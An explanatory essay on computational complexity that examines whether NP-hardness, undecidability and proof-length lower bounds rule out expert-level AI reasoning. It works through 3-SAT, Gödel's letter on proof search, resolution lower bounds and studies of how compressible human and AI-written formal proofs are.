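# Computational complexity and the feasibility of expert-level AI reasoning

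## What computational hardness means, and the argument against expert-level AI built on it

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. For thousands of useful tasks, including scheduling flights, packing boxes and laying out microchips, nobody has found a fast method that always works, and most researchers suspect that none exists. Some authors have argued that if reasoning like an expert mathematician or scientist involves tasks of this kind, engineers will never build an artificial intelligence (AI) that can do it. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what "hard" means, because complexity theorists use the word in several senses that are easily confused.

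### Problems, instances and running time

In complexity theory, a *problem* is an infinite family of questions, and an *instance* is one of those questions. An instance of the travelling salesman problem is a list of towns and a distance limit, and the question is whether some round trip visits every town within that limit. An algorithm solves the problem only if it answers every instance correctly. Theorists usually rate an algorithm by its running time on the slowest instance of each size, expressed as a function of the input size n.

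The function's growth rate is what matters. If the running time grows as n³, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight. If it grows as 2ⁿ, adding one unit to the input doubles the work. Theorists call a problem *tractable* when some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. This convention is rough, because an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is useless in practice. Windows on Theory's *Reasons to care* (2013) grants that the definition is often too permissive, but defends it as a good tool for asking whether any algorithm beats brute-force search.

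P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For the travelling salesman problem, the certificate is the tour itself, which a program can check by adding up the distances and comparing the total with the limit. A "no" has no such obvious certificate, since failing to find a short enough tour does not prove that none exists. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and it has been open for more than half a century. Some problems that look hard turn out to be in P. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, but nobody showed that it is in P until three computer scientists in Kanpur did so in 2002, as MIT Technology Review's *The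 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts.

### 3-SAT and reductions

The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. An instance is a formula over variables that can be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true at once. Take

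(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d).

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies the formula, whatever the value of d. This is easy to see with three clauses, but with several hundred, a choice that satisfies one clause may leave another unsatisfied. The obvious general method is to try assignments until one works.

3-SAT matters because other problems can be translated into it, and such a translation is called a *reduction*. Suppose someone wants to colour a map red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring countries match. They can write this as a formula with three variables for each country, one per colour. Each country gets the clause "red or green or blue", and each border gets one clause per colour that forbids both neighbours from having that colour, such as "not France-red or not Spain-red". The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly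 when the map has a colouring, so a fast solver for 3-SAT would also colour maps fast.

Every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT in a similar way. A problem with this property is *NP-hard*, and if it is also in NP, it is *NP-complete*. Fortnow, a complexity theorist, credits the initial theory to Steve Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp, and notes that an efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them. Aaronson, in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, describes these problems as re-encodings of each other. His list includes finding short proofs of theorems, which is the origin of the worry about machine mathematicians.

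Reducing one problem to another shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. The map example therefore shows that 3-SAT is at least as hard as map colouring. To show that map colouring is hard, one has to turn an arbitrary 3-SAT formula into a map. Similarly, writing an expert's task as a 3-SAT formula doesn't show that the task is hard, because easy tasks can be written that way too. A hardness proof has to turn every 3-SAT formula into a task of the kind that experts are said to manage.

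Undecidability is a more drastic limit than intractability. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in all cases, however long it runs. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that this is true of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. 3-SAT is decidable, because trying every assignment eventually gives the right answer, and the only difficulty is how long that takes. If 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, it is intractable but still decidable.

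### A formula with a hundred variables

A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all, and adding one variable would double that to about 80,000 years.

Numbers like these make hardness vivid, but they mislead, because the 40,000 years is the running time of one crude procedure and not a property of the formula. If every clause contains at least one variable without a "not", setting every variable to true solves the formula. If every clause has only two variables, the formula belongs to 2-SAT, which Gasarch's *Good but still Exp Algorithms for 3-SAT* lists as a problem in P. If the clauses use "exclusive or" in place of "or", the formula is equivalent to a system of linear equations, and Gaussian elimination can solve it for 100 variables in roughly a million steps.

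Some algorithms are faster than brute force even on formulas without helpful structure. *Applying Practice to Theory* (2008) cites a randomised algorithm by Iwama and Tamaki that solves any 3-SAT formula in time proportional to about 1.33ⁿ. For 100 variables, that comes to 2.4 × 10¹² steps, ignoring the slower-growing factors in the bound. The imaginary machine above would finish in a few millionths of a second. The algorithm still takes exponential time, so a few hundred more variables would make the problem infeasible again, but it can handle far more variables than brute force can.

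Hardness in the theorists' sense describes how the computation required grows over an infinite family of formulas, so it cannot apply to a single formula. Any single formula has one correct answer, "yes" or "no", and a program that only prints that answer is correct and very fast. A program can handle any finite collection of formulas in the same way, by storing the answers in a table. *Average-case hardness*, which concerns most instances drawn from some stated distribution, is a stronger claim and needs its own proof.

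People have solved enormous instances of NP-complete problems. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they raised that lower bound to the length of his route, proving it optimal. The number of possible tours has almost 99,000 digits. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine, far less time than checking every tour would take. Solving one large instance doesn't show whether an efficient algorithm exists for all of them, so this result doesn't bear on P versus NP. Likewise, no one could tell from the problem's NP-completeness whether the Swedish instance could be solved in practice.

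### Lower bounds, proved and assumed

A *lower bound* is a proof that a particular kind of machine needs at least a given amount of some resource to solve a problem. Unconditional lower bounds, which rest on no conjecture, are rare, and the strong ones mostly apply to restricted machines.

A recent hardness proof concerns the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. The permanent is found by taking every way to choose one entry from each row with no two in the same column, multiplying the entries in each choice, and adding up the products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on some of the products, and it can be computed in polynomial time. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits, meaning computations that only add and multiply. The proof was verified in Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable proofs.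 Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Fortnow, gives the lower bound on circuit size as 2 to a power of at least order (log n)^(4/3). This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but very slowly. If it is written as a power of n, with logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent reaches 10 only when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the bound is less than exponential, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. The bound also covers only algebraic circuits. Programs in general can do things that such circuits cannot, and Fortnow considers P versus NP still far out of reach.

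Unconditional lower bounds can also have little practical effect. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's claim that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and essentially no fewer. Many of his colleagues had been confident that the exponent was 2. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the difference is a factor of ten, ignoring constants. If the proof holds, it is a landmark for theorists, but matrix multiplication remains practical.

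Most hardness results that people apply to AI are conditional. An NP-hardness proof for a problem X shows that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of X. Most researchers believe P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) quotes the complexity theorist Michael Sipser, who worked on the question for years in the 1980s, as seeing "no road map" to a proof.

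P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, but it would not by itself imply that 3-SAT takes exponential time, because some functions grow faster than every polynomial but slower than an exponential. One example is 2^√n. At n = 100 it equals 1,024, while n³ is a million, and it does not overtake n³ for good until n is around 850. The exponential time hypothesis is the separate and stronger conjecture that 3-SAT needs fully exponential time. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, still thought exponential hardness a reasonable conjecture, but OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof of the hypothesis in October 2026, and The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that specialists are organising an independent review.

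### The argument, premise by premise

The argument against expert-level AI has many versions. Most of them fit one form:

1. Expert reasoning requires solving problem X.
2. X is hard, in some stated sense.
3. The hardness result binds any AI system.
4. So nobody can build an AI system that reasons at expert level.

The argument is valid only if "solving X" means the same thing in both premises. NP-hardness is about algorithms that are right on every instance. If premise 2 uses "solving" in that sense, premise 1 has to claim that experts get every instance of X right, at any size, in reasonable time. It is difficult to think of an NP-hard problem for which anyone believes this.

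In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson calls it a "forehead-bangingly common misunderstanding" to think that P ≠ NP would keep computers from replacing human mathematicians. He sees no reason why a computer could not simulate a brain, neuron by neuron if necessary, and P ≠ NP would not change that. He thinks P ≠ NP does suggest that even machines that had overtaken humans would lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery, as humans do now.

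Premise 3 is stronger, at least where the result covers computation in general. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) reviewed proposals for physical devices that might escape the limits on ordinary computers, from soap bubbles and protein folding to quantum computers and closed timelike curves. He did not believe that any of them would solve NP-complete problems efficiently. But if he is right, the limit applies to brains too, so it cannot be what separates experts from machines. Where the result covers only one kind of machine, premise 3 is weak because engineers can build another kind.

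Much therefore depends on what counts as expert-level reasoning. It is sensible to define it by what experts do, so that a system reasons at expert level if it solves the kinds of mathematical and scientific problems that human specialists solve, about as often and as reliably. Specialists leave most open problems unsolved, make mistakes, and choose questions they think they have a chance of answering. This definition does not require a system to solve every instance of a problem, which a sceptic may consider too lenient, but no mathematician has ever met that requirement.

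The definition does have a cost. It is not a mathematical one. Nobody has written down the set of problems that experts meet, or how often each sort turns up, and without that no theorem applies to expert reasoning directly. Whoever defends premise 1 has to supply the missing link. (The gap cuts both ways: it also stops anyone from proving that the task is easy.)

The conclusion that "nobody can build it" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no such program exists, which would take an undecidability result to prove. It may mean that the program exists but would run too slowly to be useful, and NP-hardness is relevant to this second meaning. Or it may mean that a fast program exists but nobody can find it, whether by writing it or by training a model on data. In encryption, for example, a program that holds the secret key decrypts messages quickly, but as far as anyone knows, an outsider cannot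 work out that program from examples in any reasonable time. The Ingenia theorem, which Iris van Rooij and colleagues published in 2024, is an attempt to show something similar about human-like AI. Finally, it may mean only that one architecture cannot run the program. A single-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, cannot compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is on, but a network with two layers can.

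Someone who accepted these claims would respond to each one differently. One would change the architecture if the limit applied only to that architecture, and look for other data, other methods or more built-in structure if it applied to training. If the program is too slow in the worst case, one can aim to solve only the cases that arise in practice, or accept approximate answers. Even if a problem is undecidable, a program can answer many questions correctly and sometimes give up, as mathematicians do.

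### A taxonomy of sceptical arguments

Published arguments rarely announce which of these claims they make. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, tries to sort them. His subject is autoregressive language models, the systems that produce text one piece at a time, and the ability in dispute is "human-level language generation". He admits that this is hard to formalise; one option he mentions is an extended Turing test in which experts probe the system's knowledge and reasoning. He distinguishes five claims:

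- No computer can do it. Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern true statements that a formal system cannot prove, belongs here when someone makes it directly.
- Computers can do it in principle, but not in feasible time. Guerzhoy puts Jerry Fodor's argument from the "frame problem" here, on the ground that the problem is intractable in general.
- Computers can do it in feasible time, but language models cannot learn to do it from a feasible amount of data. Van Rooij and colleagues are his model case.
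- Language models lack the capacity to represent what is needed. His example is the comparison of language models to n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding ones and so cannot add two arbitrary integers.
- Human language is not a computational process in the first place, and to expect it of a computer is a category error.

The first four claims correspond to the four readings of "nobody can build it". The category-error claim is different because no lower bound could support or refute it. Guerzhoy also splits the claims about computability and about feasible time into a definite version ("is intractable") and a hedged one ("may be intractable"). The definite version needs a proof, while the hedged one is a conjecture or an intuition. Fodor's argument counts as hedged because he does not claim that humans always solve the exact frame problem.

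Guerzhoy's main finding is that a surprising number of the arguments are about learning, even when they sound like stronger claims. Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack world models is an example. Sufficiently large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the question is whether training on text will produce the right one. The finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy classifies arguments. By default, he treats the claim that a model does not encode some mechanism as a claim about learning, and another reader could classify some of the same arguments as claims about representation. He also works from a handful of prominent cases, not a systematic sample. Still, he has a good reason for his rule, and it makes the reclassified arguments testable. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that completing the prompt "Three plus five equals"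 was beyond GPT-2 and any pure language model. Guerzhoy thinks this is most likely a claim about learning, in which case GPT-3's success at arithmetic counts against it.

Guerzhoy classifies arguments, whereas an older survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), classifies theorems by mechanism: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. "Unlearnability" appears in its table under both deduction and intractability, because some of the theorems show that the learnability of certain problems is undecidable, while another concerns the computing power that learning takes. A claim that something "cannot be learned" is therefore ambiguous until we know which theorem it refers to. Brcic and Yampolskiy also found that certain impossibility theorems are too specific, or have implicit assumptions that limit their use.

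The arguments about feasible time and about learning assume, explicitly or implicitly, that P ≠ NP or, relatedly, that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently either. Guerzhoy judges that even the arguments he can state precisely are far from provable. Usually, either cognitive science cannot yet specify what human reasoners compute, which leaves premise 1 unsupported, or the available theorem covers the worst case when the claim is about the typical case.

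## How hard it is to find proofs

Of the problems studied in complexity theory, proving theorems is the closest to a mathematician's work. If premise 1 of the argument, that expert reasoning requires solving some hard problem X, holds anywhere, it should hold here. A formal proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of a few fixed rules. Checking a proof can be tedious but requires no ingenuity, and the hardness results are about finding one.

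### No program can settle every statement

First-order logic is the standard formal language for mathematics. It builds statements from "and", "or", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in this language, whether it has a proof.

Turing's method, in modern terms, was a reduction from the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a first-order statement meaning "if a machine starts like this and follows these rules, then at some point it stops", where the rules are M's. If M stops after 500 steps, a proof of the statement can follow the run step by step. If M never stops, its endless run is a case in which the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so the statement is not logically valid and has no proof. A program that could decide whether any given statement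 is provable could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which no program can do.

A program can go through all strings of symbols in order of length and check whether each one proves the statement. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, and its user never learns that there is no proof. If we could compute an upper bound on the length of a statement's shortest proof, the program could stop once it reached that length. But *On the complexity of Gödel's proof predicate* notes that undecidability rules out any such computable bound. Even if we allow 10^(10ⁿ) symbols for a statement of n symbols, some provable statement has no proof that short.

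### Searching for a short proof

Mathematicians cannot read proofs of unlimited length, so a more realistic question is whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This question is decidable, because only finitely many strings are that short. A computer can check a proposed proof of 1,000 symbols in well under a second. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives 50¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, or about 10¹⁶⁹⁹. At 10¹⁸ strings a second, a machine would check about 10³⁰ of them in 40,000 years.

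Nobody would search like this, because nearly all strings are gibberish. Suppose instead that a program generates only legal steps, with ten to choose from at each point, and that the proof takes 50 steps. That leaves 10⁵⁰ sequences, which is still far too many to search. If something cut the ten options down to two, there would be 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁵, and the same machine would finish in about a millisecond. Whether the search is feasible therefore depends almost entirely on how well the searcher prunes.

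The bounded-proof problem is in NP, since the proof is the certificate. It is also NP-hard, by a reduction from 3-SAT. Take a 3-SAT formula with variables x₁ to xₘ, and a property P. The statement to prove is that if one object has P and another lacks it, then there are objects x₁ to xₘ that make the formula true when each variable is read as "this object has P". If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the statement has a short proof, which picks the right object for each variable and verifies the clauses. If it has none, no choice of objects works, so the statement has no proof of any length. A fast method for the bounded-proof problem would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT. The logician Sam Buss showed in *On Gödel’s Theorems on Lengths of Proofs II* (1995) that the problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which has no "for every" or "there is".

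The difficulty also depends on how proof length is measured. In *The undecidability of k-provability*, Buss (1991) showed that it is undecidable whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines in the sequent calculus, a standard formal system for first-order logic. A single line can be arbitrarily long, so limiting the number of lines still leaves infinitely many candidate proofs.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

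Kurt Gödel saw the importance of the bounded-proof problem long before anyone defined NP. In March 1956 he wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof n symbols long. He asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine on the hardest formulas. The letter came to light around 1989. In *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, Urquhart (2014) writes that Gödel's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP.

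Gödel concluded that if the number of steps needed to search for a proof of n symbols grew only as k·n or k·n², for some constant k, a machine could completely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. The mathematician could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further. With k = 1,000 and proofs of up to a million symbols, k·n² is 10¹⁵ steps, which a processor running 10¹⁰ steps a second would finish in a little over a day.

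Gödel also remarked that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n, and Buss supplied a proof. This lower bound is very weak and is consistent with everything Gödel hoped for. Nobody has proved that the number of steps must grow faster than every polynomial, and doing so would settle P versus NP.

Complexity theorists, including Aaronson and Avi Wigderson, have since restated Gödel's point in modern terms: if P = NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems is practical, computers could find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. Practicality is a separate condition because a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use.

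### Whether P ≠ NP protects mathematicians

A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would be sufficient for automating proof search, but it doesn't follow that one is necessary. Aaronson complains that many people misunderstand this and believe that if P ≠ NP, then nobody can automate the work of mathematicians.

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time procedure for deciding whether a statement has a proof of length at most n gives a wrong answer for some combinations of statement and n. But this doesn't determine which ones, so a procedure might still be right about every statement that has ever appeared in a journal. Mathematicians are also far from being able to solve the general problem. They took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, and a number theorist asked whether a random-looking formula with 500 variables is satisfiable would probably give it to a computer.

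A defender of the converse could claim that mathematicians are good at a special class of statements and that machines will never match them there. The NP-hardness of the general problem does not support this claim, though it may be true, because special cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy. The defender could instead claim that the statements mathematicians work on are typically hard for any algorithm. No theorem shows this, and it would make the success of mathematicians harder to explain.

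If P ≠ NP, we can't use Gödel's stopping rule, though mathematicians have always worked without it. A person or computer that searches for a proof of a given length and fails to find one can't, in general, conclude that none exists.

### Pigeons, boxes and resolution

Some lower bounds on proof length don't depend on any unproven conjecture. The best-known one concerns the pigeonhole principle, which most children accept: if n pigeons go into n − 1 boxes, some box contains at least two.

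This can be written as a formula with one variable for each combination of pigeon and box, which is true if that pigeon is in that box. For each pigeon, one clause requires it to be in at least one box. For each box and each pair of pigeons, another clause rules out both being in that box. For 11 pigeons and 10 boxes, this gives 110 variables and 561 clauses. The task is to prove that no assignment satisfies all the clauses.

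Resolution is a proof system with one rule, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". If repeated use of the rule produces an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the original clauses contradict each other. For example, with two pigeons and one box, the clauses are "pigeon 1 is in the box", "pigeon 2 is in the box" and "not both". Resolving the first with the third gives "pigeon 2 is not in the box", and resolving that with the second gives the empty clause. A resolution proof is a natural candidate for the certificate that a "no" answer lacks, so Worrell, in lecture notes on logic, asks whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short resolution proof.

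Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial in the length of the pigeonhole formula bounds the length of its shortest resolution proof. The proof length grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, but the formula's length grows roughly as the cube of that number, so the bound is weaker when expressed in terms of the formula's length. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, describe Haken's bound as superpolynomial and credit exponential bounds to later authors who extended his technique.

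The ordinary proof of the pigeonhole principle takes two lines. If each of the n − 1 boxes held at most one pigeon, there would be at most n − 1 pigeons, but there are n. Resolution cannot use this argument directly, because its clauses refer only to particular pigeons in particular boxes and it has no convenient way to express a count.

*Extended resolution* removes the difficulty with a small change to the system. It also lets the prover introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. Suppose that 11 pigeons sit in 10 boxes, with no two sharing a box. If pigeon 11 leaves, and any pigeon then in box 10 moves into the box that pigeon 11 left, 10 pigeons sit in 9 boxes, still with no two sharing. The new variable for "pigeon i is now in box j" abbreviates "pigeon i was in box j, or pigeon i was in box 10 and pigeon 11 was in box j". After nine such rounds, two pigeons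 are in one box, which contradicts the assumption. Each round takes a number of steps polynomial in n, so the whole proof has polynomial length, as Haken notes in his paper proving the lower bound.

Haken's theorem therefore applies only to resolution, and a reasoner who gets stuck on the pigeonhole principle there can change to another proof system. The theorem matters in practice for SAT solvers, many of which in effect build resolution proofs. Stronger proof systems may well have hard formulas of their own, and most theorists suspect that no system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula. But a sceptic who wants to use such a bound against AI has to show that the AI system is confined to the proof system in question, and a program that can write down definitions is not confined to resolution.

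### Short statements whose proofs are enormous

Two decades before his letter, Gödel had found that proof length can depend even more strongly on the proof system. First-order arithmetic makes statements about whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic also makes statements about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on. By Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936, as Buss states it in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, moving up one level makes some proofs far shorter. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of the lower level has a proof of m steps at the higher level but no proof shorter than f(m) steps at the lower one. Gödel measured length in steps and published no proof of the theorem. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof.

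Some short statements have only very long proofs in a given formal system. Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary mathematics, and consider the statement "T has no proof of 0 = 1 in fewer than k symbols". For k = 10¹⁰⁰, the statement fits on one line, but Pavel Pudlák showed that its shortest proof in T has length at least proportional to √k. Ignoring constants, that is at least 10⁵⁰ symbols. P = NP would not help, because the proof would still be too long for anyone to write down. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) uses Pudlák's result as an example.

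If one adds to T the axiom that T is consistent, the same statement takes only a few lines to prove, because if T has no proof of 0 = 1, it has none in fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The reader has to find this extra assumption believable. Penrose's argument about human minds relies on a similar step. A computer can adopt the new axiom as easily as a person can, though neither can prove inside T that doing so is safe.

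These examples show that a short statement may have no usable proof in a given system. It is less clear whether this ever happens to statements that mathematicians care about. Aksenov and colleagues regard statements like the one about T as logical curiosities. But they also raise the possibility, which nobody can rule out, that the shortest proof of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) is 10¹⁰⁰ lines long.

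### Why anyone finds proofs

With all these obstacles, it is surprising that mathematicians find any proofs. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* (2022), the mathematician Timothy Gowers asks what features of the proofs they do find let them find those proofs in a reasonable amount of time. More narrowly, he asks how people prune the search so well that they seem to backtrack remarkably little.

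His broad answer is that mathematicians look at only a tiny fraction of the statements they could write down, and that the proofs they find have much more structure than the formal definition of a proof requires. He speculates that there may also be "utterly bizarre and idea-free proofs" of concise statements, which nobody will discover because the search would take too long.

*Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022), a commentary on the 54-page plan behind the project, separates two questions that Gowers combines in his answer. The first is what distinguishes interesting statements with satisfying proofs from the rest of formal mathematics. The second is why people can feasibly find those proofs. A good description of human mathematics would address the first question but might not address the second.

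Published proofs are also a biased sample, because they include only the proofs that somebody found. If people can find only structured proofs, then every published proof will have structure, whether or not most of the statements mathematicians pose have structured proofs. Unsolved problems would be a better test, but nobody knows what their proofs look like or whether they have any. Gowers's answer is plausible, but it needs a measure of structure that doesn't depend on someone having found a proof.

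### Measuring the structure of human proofs

Several recent papers use compression as that measure. They treat a definition or lemma as an abbreviation that a writer states once and then cites by name, just as extended resolution abbreviates a combination of variables. In *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, Wernhard and Zombori (2025) treat Metamath, a library of formal proofs, as a grammar that compresses a collection of gigantic proof trees. A grammar here is a set of rules for expanding names into longer expressions.

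Aksenov and colleagues measured how much human mathematics compresses proofs and definitions. They used the October 2025 version of mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, which had nearly 500,000 definitions and theorems. For each entry, they counted the words and symbols in its text, then calculated its length if every definition and lemma were repeatedly replaced by its contents until none were left to expand. A typical entry has 50 to 120 words and symbols, regardless of how many layers of earlier results it rests on, but each layer roughly doubles the expanded length. The longest entry has about 300 layers and expands to around 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Even running in k·n² steps, Gödel's machine would be useless on such a proof in expanded form, though a person can read the version in mathlib.

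The paper's explanation starts from ordinary numerals. Writing 5,000 in tally marks takes 5,000 strokes, but with extra symbols for ten, a hundred and a thousand it takes only five symbols. A handful of abbreviations shortens numbers exponentially. But there are so many arbitrary strings of letters that abbreviations shorten most of them by only a constant factor, unless the number of abbreviations grows exponentially. The mathlib figures fit the pattern for numerals rather than the one for strings. The paper infers from this that human mathematics is a thin, highly compressible part of formal mathematics.

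This is some support for Gowers, but mathlib's contributors review one another's proofs, so its short entries may partly reflect what reviewers will accept. Compressibility also varies between areas of mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), by Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, observes that ten pages are often enough for a paper in algebra, while the geometer Cliff Taubes finds it difficult to write a paper of fewer than 100 pages. Self-contained, reusable lemmas seem harder to find in analysis.

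Both papers place theorems of the form "this long formula is unsatisfiable", for formulas without special structure, outside human mathematics. Aksenov and colleagues say that proofs of such theorems are believed to be exponentially long, and that radically shorter proofs would contradict P ≠ NP. The belief about length is widespread, but the claim about P ≠ NP is too strong. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof, "no" answers would have certificates as "yes" answers do. Most theorists doubt this, but as far as anyone knows it is compatible with P ≠ NP, because the short proofs might exist but be hard to find. P ≠ NP is also about the worst case, so it implies nothing about typical formulas.

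### Whether structure makes proofs findable

The main weakness of compression as an answer to Gowers is that a short proof can still be hard to find. The bounded-proof problem is hard even though it concerns only short proofs. For example, the claim that a certain 600-digit number has a divisor in a given range may have a one-line proof that names the divisor. A computer can check that proof with one division, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find it. Compression explains how a person can write down and read an argument that would otherwise run to 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, but not how anyone thought of it.

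Gowers's later work addresses this second question. *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (2025) proposes collecting proofs in which every step is a standard move that would occur to someone in that position. Suppose the goal is to show that f takes the value 1 somewhere, where f(x) is the exponential of a polynomial. The function is continuous, and the goal looks like the conclusion of the intermediate value theorem, so the theorem comes to mind. A prover may bring in a theorem only if it is obvious in this sense. As a rough test, it should be among the first things that ChatGPT suggests when given a fair prompt.

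Another standard technique is to postpone choosing an object. A prover who needs an object with a difficult property can continue the proof as if they had it, write down what the rest of the argument requires of it, and then look for an object that meets those requirements. This can replace a blind search through all objects with a much smaller search.

The project makes Gowers's answer testable. If mathematicians can break most proofs down into obvious moves, the structure he has in mind exists and can guide a search. If they try hard and still can't do this for many important proofs, that is evidence against his answer. Gowers himself mentions a possible example, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt's solution of the cap-set problem, which uses polynomials in a way that looks like magic. The idea came from an earlier paper by Croot, Lev and Pach, where it simply appears in the first lemma.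 A weakness of the test is that people may count too many steps as obvious. If a language model suggests an inspired step because it has seen the proof, the step will pass as obvious.

Evidence against Gowers could also come from machines that find good proofs by brute search, without anything like human structure. In the same 2025 post he argued that language models mostly guess and check, so current approaches would plateau before reaching research-level problems. That forecast has held up poorly. By October 2026 OpenAI had published a library of 524 AI-written mathematics projects in Lean. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of them, with about 36,000 theorems, and compared their proofs with mathlib's.

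OpenAI's proofs are structured, but they often repeat pieces they could reuse. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and reused, and how much of that saving the proof achieves. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the possible saving and OpenAI's achieve 31%. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the figures are 86% and 55%. OpenAI's proofs also contain many useless intermediate claims, and 40% of the proofs would be shorter without them, compared with 13% in mathlib.

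So a system can find research-level proofs that are much less economical than mathlib's, which counts against the idea that human tidiness is what makes a proof findable. This does not show that the machines found the idea-free proofs Gowers speculated about. With automation set aside, Aryal found OpenAI's proofs no more compressible than mathlib's, so they are not full of repetition that a human would have removed. The AI-written proofs are also first drafts, whereas hundreds of people have polished mathlib. And they build on mathlib, so the search that produced them started from definitions and lemmas that people had already chosen.

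## Worst-case hardness and the problems experts actually meet

A worst-case result, such as the NP-hardness of finding short proofs, does not show whether the instances experts meet are hard. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that problem X is hard, therefore needs a stronger sense of "hard" that covers those instances. Theorists have had such a notion since the 1980s, but nobody has managed to apply it to an expert's work.

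### Hard on average

Whether a problem is hard on average depends on the *distribution* of its instances, which is how likely each one is to occur. For example, 3-SAT is easy when the formulas have very few clauses relative to the number of variables, because almost any sensible method then finds a satisfying assignment.

Defining "easy on average" by average running time is unreliable, because squaring the running time can turn a small average into an exponential one. An algorithm that takes n steps on nearly all inputs but 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/2ⁿ of them has an average running time of only about n + 1. If a follow-up computation takes the square of that time, its average is more than 2ⁿ. Leonid Levin proposed a definition that avoids this problem, and Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, gives an equivalent version. The algorithm receives an instance and a tolerance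 δ. It may answer "don't know" on at most a fraction δ of the instances, it must never be wrong, and its running time must be polynomial in both n and 1/δ. For example, if the running time is n²/δ, cutting the failures from one in a hundred to one in a thousand takes ten times as long. A looser definition lets the algorithm give wrong answers on the fraction δ, which is closer to how experts behave.

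For a few problems, typical instances are provably about as hard as the worst ones. One is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x given the remainder of gˣ on division by p, where p is a large prime and g is a number whose powers give every remainder from 1 to p − 1. A program that solves this for only a tenth of the remainders can be used to solve it for any remainder y. One chooses a random r, multiplies y by gʳ, and gives the program the remainder of the result, which is equally likely to be any of those from 1 to p − 1. With a new r each time, the program succeeds after about ten attempts on average, and subtracting r from its answer gives x. Nobody knows how to do anything similar for 3-SAT, so its worst-case hardness doesn't show that typical formulas are hard.

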